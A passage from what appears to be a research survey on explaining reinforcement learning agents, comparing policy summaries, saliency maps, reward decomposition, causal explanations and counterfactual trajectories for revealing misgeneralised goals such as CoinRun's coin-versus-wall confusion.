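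General rules about what agents tend to learn are not reliable enough to supply what the selected decisions leave out. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour, in 89% of 102 cases.

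The best remedy is to look for levels in which the possible goals call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this during training by choosing levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

If an agent ignores the coin, levels that place the coin out of its way will have high regret, so training will concentrate on them. In grid worlds, this training made agents more likely to learn the intended goal, though some still learned the wrong one. The same search could select levels for a summary, but it requires a simulator that can produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

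For simple tasks, a reader can examine the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree was short enough for a reader to see the misgeneralised goal without designing any test levels. Reading the policy would be much harder if the agent saw only pixels.

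### Adding reasons to the clips

Other researchers have tried to supply the missing reasons by adding explanations of single decisions to a summary. Huber and colleagues overlaid their Pac-Man clips with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice. They trained three agents: one played for the normal score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received a large penalty when a ghost caught it. Each of the 133 participants saw one of four kinds of summary. They compared the agents and selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones.

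| Summary | Object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Typical play | 1.5 | 54% |
| Typical play with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.5 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Without saliency maps, better clips improved both results significantly, but adding the maps made no significant difference to either. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better, scoring 2.13 on average against 1.50 without maps, though this difference could also be due to chance. They scored higher mainly because they noticed that the agents paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. Most participants never mentioned the maps when explaining their answers, and one didn't know whether to prefer an agent that looked around more or one that focused on a small area.

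Better maps might not solve the CoinRun problem. Langosco and colleagues made a map of what affected the critic's estimates, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Someone viewing this map could easily conclude that the agent's goal was the coin.

Dividing the reward into parts seems to help people more. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that learn a separate action value for each part of the reward and add them up:

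$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

For a driving agent, the parts of the reward might be for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Septon and colleagues showed the value of each part as a bar beside each selected state and asked people what the agent's priorities were. The bars helped more than HIGHLIGHTS did, and using both helped further when two agents had similar priorities.

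However, the bars show which rewards the agent's value estimates predict, and these can differ from what the agent pursues. CoinRun has a single reward, for the coin, so its only bar would be labelled "coin" even though the estimates respond to the wall. The agent must also learn a separate value estimate for each reward, so the method can't simply be added to a finished agent that has only one.

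Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, trace an action back to earlier states and actions. They begin with a diagram of which quantities can affect which others, then use recorded runs to learn the strength of each link. To measure the importance of an earlier feature, they change it by a small amount $\delta$, follow the effects forward and see how far the later action moves:

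$$w = \frac{|\text{action after the change} - \text{original action}|}{\delta}$$

When an action can't change gradually, as in the card game Blackjack, the change in the action's value is measured instead. In one game, recent actions affected the last decision more than early ones did, while the player's hand and the dealer's card mattered about equally at every step. A list of separate state-action pairs would not show these links between earlier steps and the last decision.

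The links describe influences in the world, which don't always match the variables the policy uses. In one test, a car had to stop at a given point, and its policy used only the distance remaining. The distance already travelled received the same peak importance, 0.502, because changing it also changes the distance remaining. That score is reasonable as a measure of what affected the action, but it could mislead someone who wants to know which variables the policy uses.

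The method also can't separate causes that always occur together. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the end wall are always side by side, so recorded runs from those levels fit a policy that responds to either one. Wang and colleagues' method needs someone to supply the diagram or an algorithm to discover it, and they expect difficulties with images. They haven't tested whether the explanations help people.

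### Harm that costs no reward

Every ranking depends on the outcome it measures. Suppose the robot scrapes paint off a wall when it goes straight at A, and going left or right would avoid this. The reward doesn't account for the damage, so all three actions still have a value of 1, and every measure based on reward gives A an importance of 0. A summary of the top three decisions would leave out the robot's only harmful action.

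One can rank the decisions again for a different outcome. With the method by Pouget and colleagues, for example, success could mean that the robot never scrapes the wall. If the recordings show when the robot scrapes the wall, one can relabel the existing mutant runs, in which a default action replaces some of the robot's own actions, without running any new ones.

The choice of default action then matters. If the default is to repeat the previous action and the robot arrives at A going straight, it scrapes the wall in every run, so there are no successes to compare with the failures. Random default actions would avoid the wall on two thirds of the mutated visits to A. With a mutation rate of 1/2 and default actions counted as the suspicious element, the Ochiai formula would then give A a score of 0.29 and the irrelevant decision at B a score of 0.58. The harmful decision at A therefore comes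 last, because the ranking is designed to find decisions that protect the outcome. Counting the robot's own actions as suspicious instead raises A's score to 0.87 and leaves B's at 0.58.

Separate action values for each part of the reward can also reveal conflicts that don't show up in the total. Suppose turning left is worth 5 for speed and 1 for safety, and turning right is worth 1 for speed and 5 for safety. Both total 6, so the gap between the best and worst action is 0, but the gap for safety alone is 4. Ranking states by the gap for each part of the reward would show that the choice matters.

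If the reward leaves out a kind of harm that someone has thought of, one can still estimate how much of it follows each action by running the agent and counting. It is also useful to add a few randomly chosen clips to the top-ranked ones to help find harms that nobody has thought of, since a viewer may notice a scraped wall without looking for it.

### States outside the sampled runs

A ranking can't measure the importance of a state that no run reached. Pouget and colleagues give such states the lowest possible score, which makes an untested decision look the same as one that proved unimportant. Listing the untested states separately would be better. Mutant runs add some unfamiliar states, but only those that the default actions happen to reach.

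State abstraction gives a whole group of states one score, which hides differences between them. Suppose a group contains 20 equally common situations, and the default action always causes failure in one of them but never in the others. Replacing the policy's action with the default would then raise the group's failure rate by only five percentage points, so a vital decision could rank low. The policy may also take different actions within a group, and then no single action can summarise what it does.

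The default also affects whether states can be merged safely. Pouget and colleagues note that merging mirror-image states in CartPole would not work if the default were always to move right, because moving right would help a pole leaning right but topple one leaning left. If the recordings keep the original states, one can check whether the policy's actions or the failure rates differ within each group, and split the groups where they do.

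*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to show people how an agent behaves in unfamiliar states. The method pauses the agent at a random point in a run, and a second policy takes it somewhere it would not normally go. The agent then continues by itself, and viewers watch videos of what it does next. Because the second policy uses only ordinary actions, the agent cannot reach an impossible state.

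Frost and colleagues tested this in a grid world with four rooms. The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room but usually failed when it started in another. People watched ten videos, then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three continuations was the agent's. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Videos shown | Correct continuation chosen | Success or failure predicted |
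|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36% | 69% |

People who watched random runs or critical states did much worse than chance in the first task. All their videos came from the room where the agent did well, and one of the wrong continuations showed a policy that always succeeded. Frost and colleagues observed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one place would do well everywhere. Counterfactual trajectories seem to have corrected this assumption, but raised accuracy only to about chance. Each group had just ten people. In the second task, which asked whether the agent would succeed from a given state, the differences were not significant.

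Frost and colleagues also avoided the difficult part of the method in their experiment. They programmed the second policy by hand to visit all reachable states evenly, which is feasible in four small rooms but not in most real tasks. They expect the method to help when the agent starts somewhere new or when only a few parts of the environment change, but not when the environment works differently everywhere or when the new states can't be reached in training. In CoinRun, no sequence of moves can put the coin in a different place, so someone has to change the level itself to see what the agent does when the coin is elsewhere.
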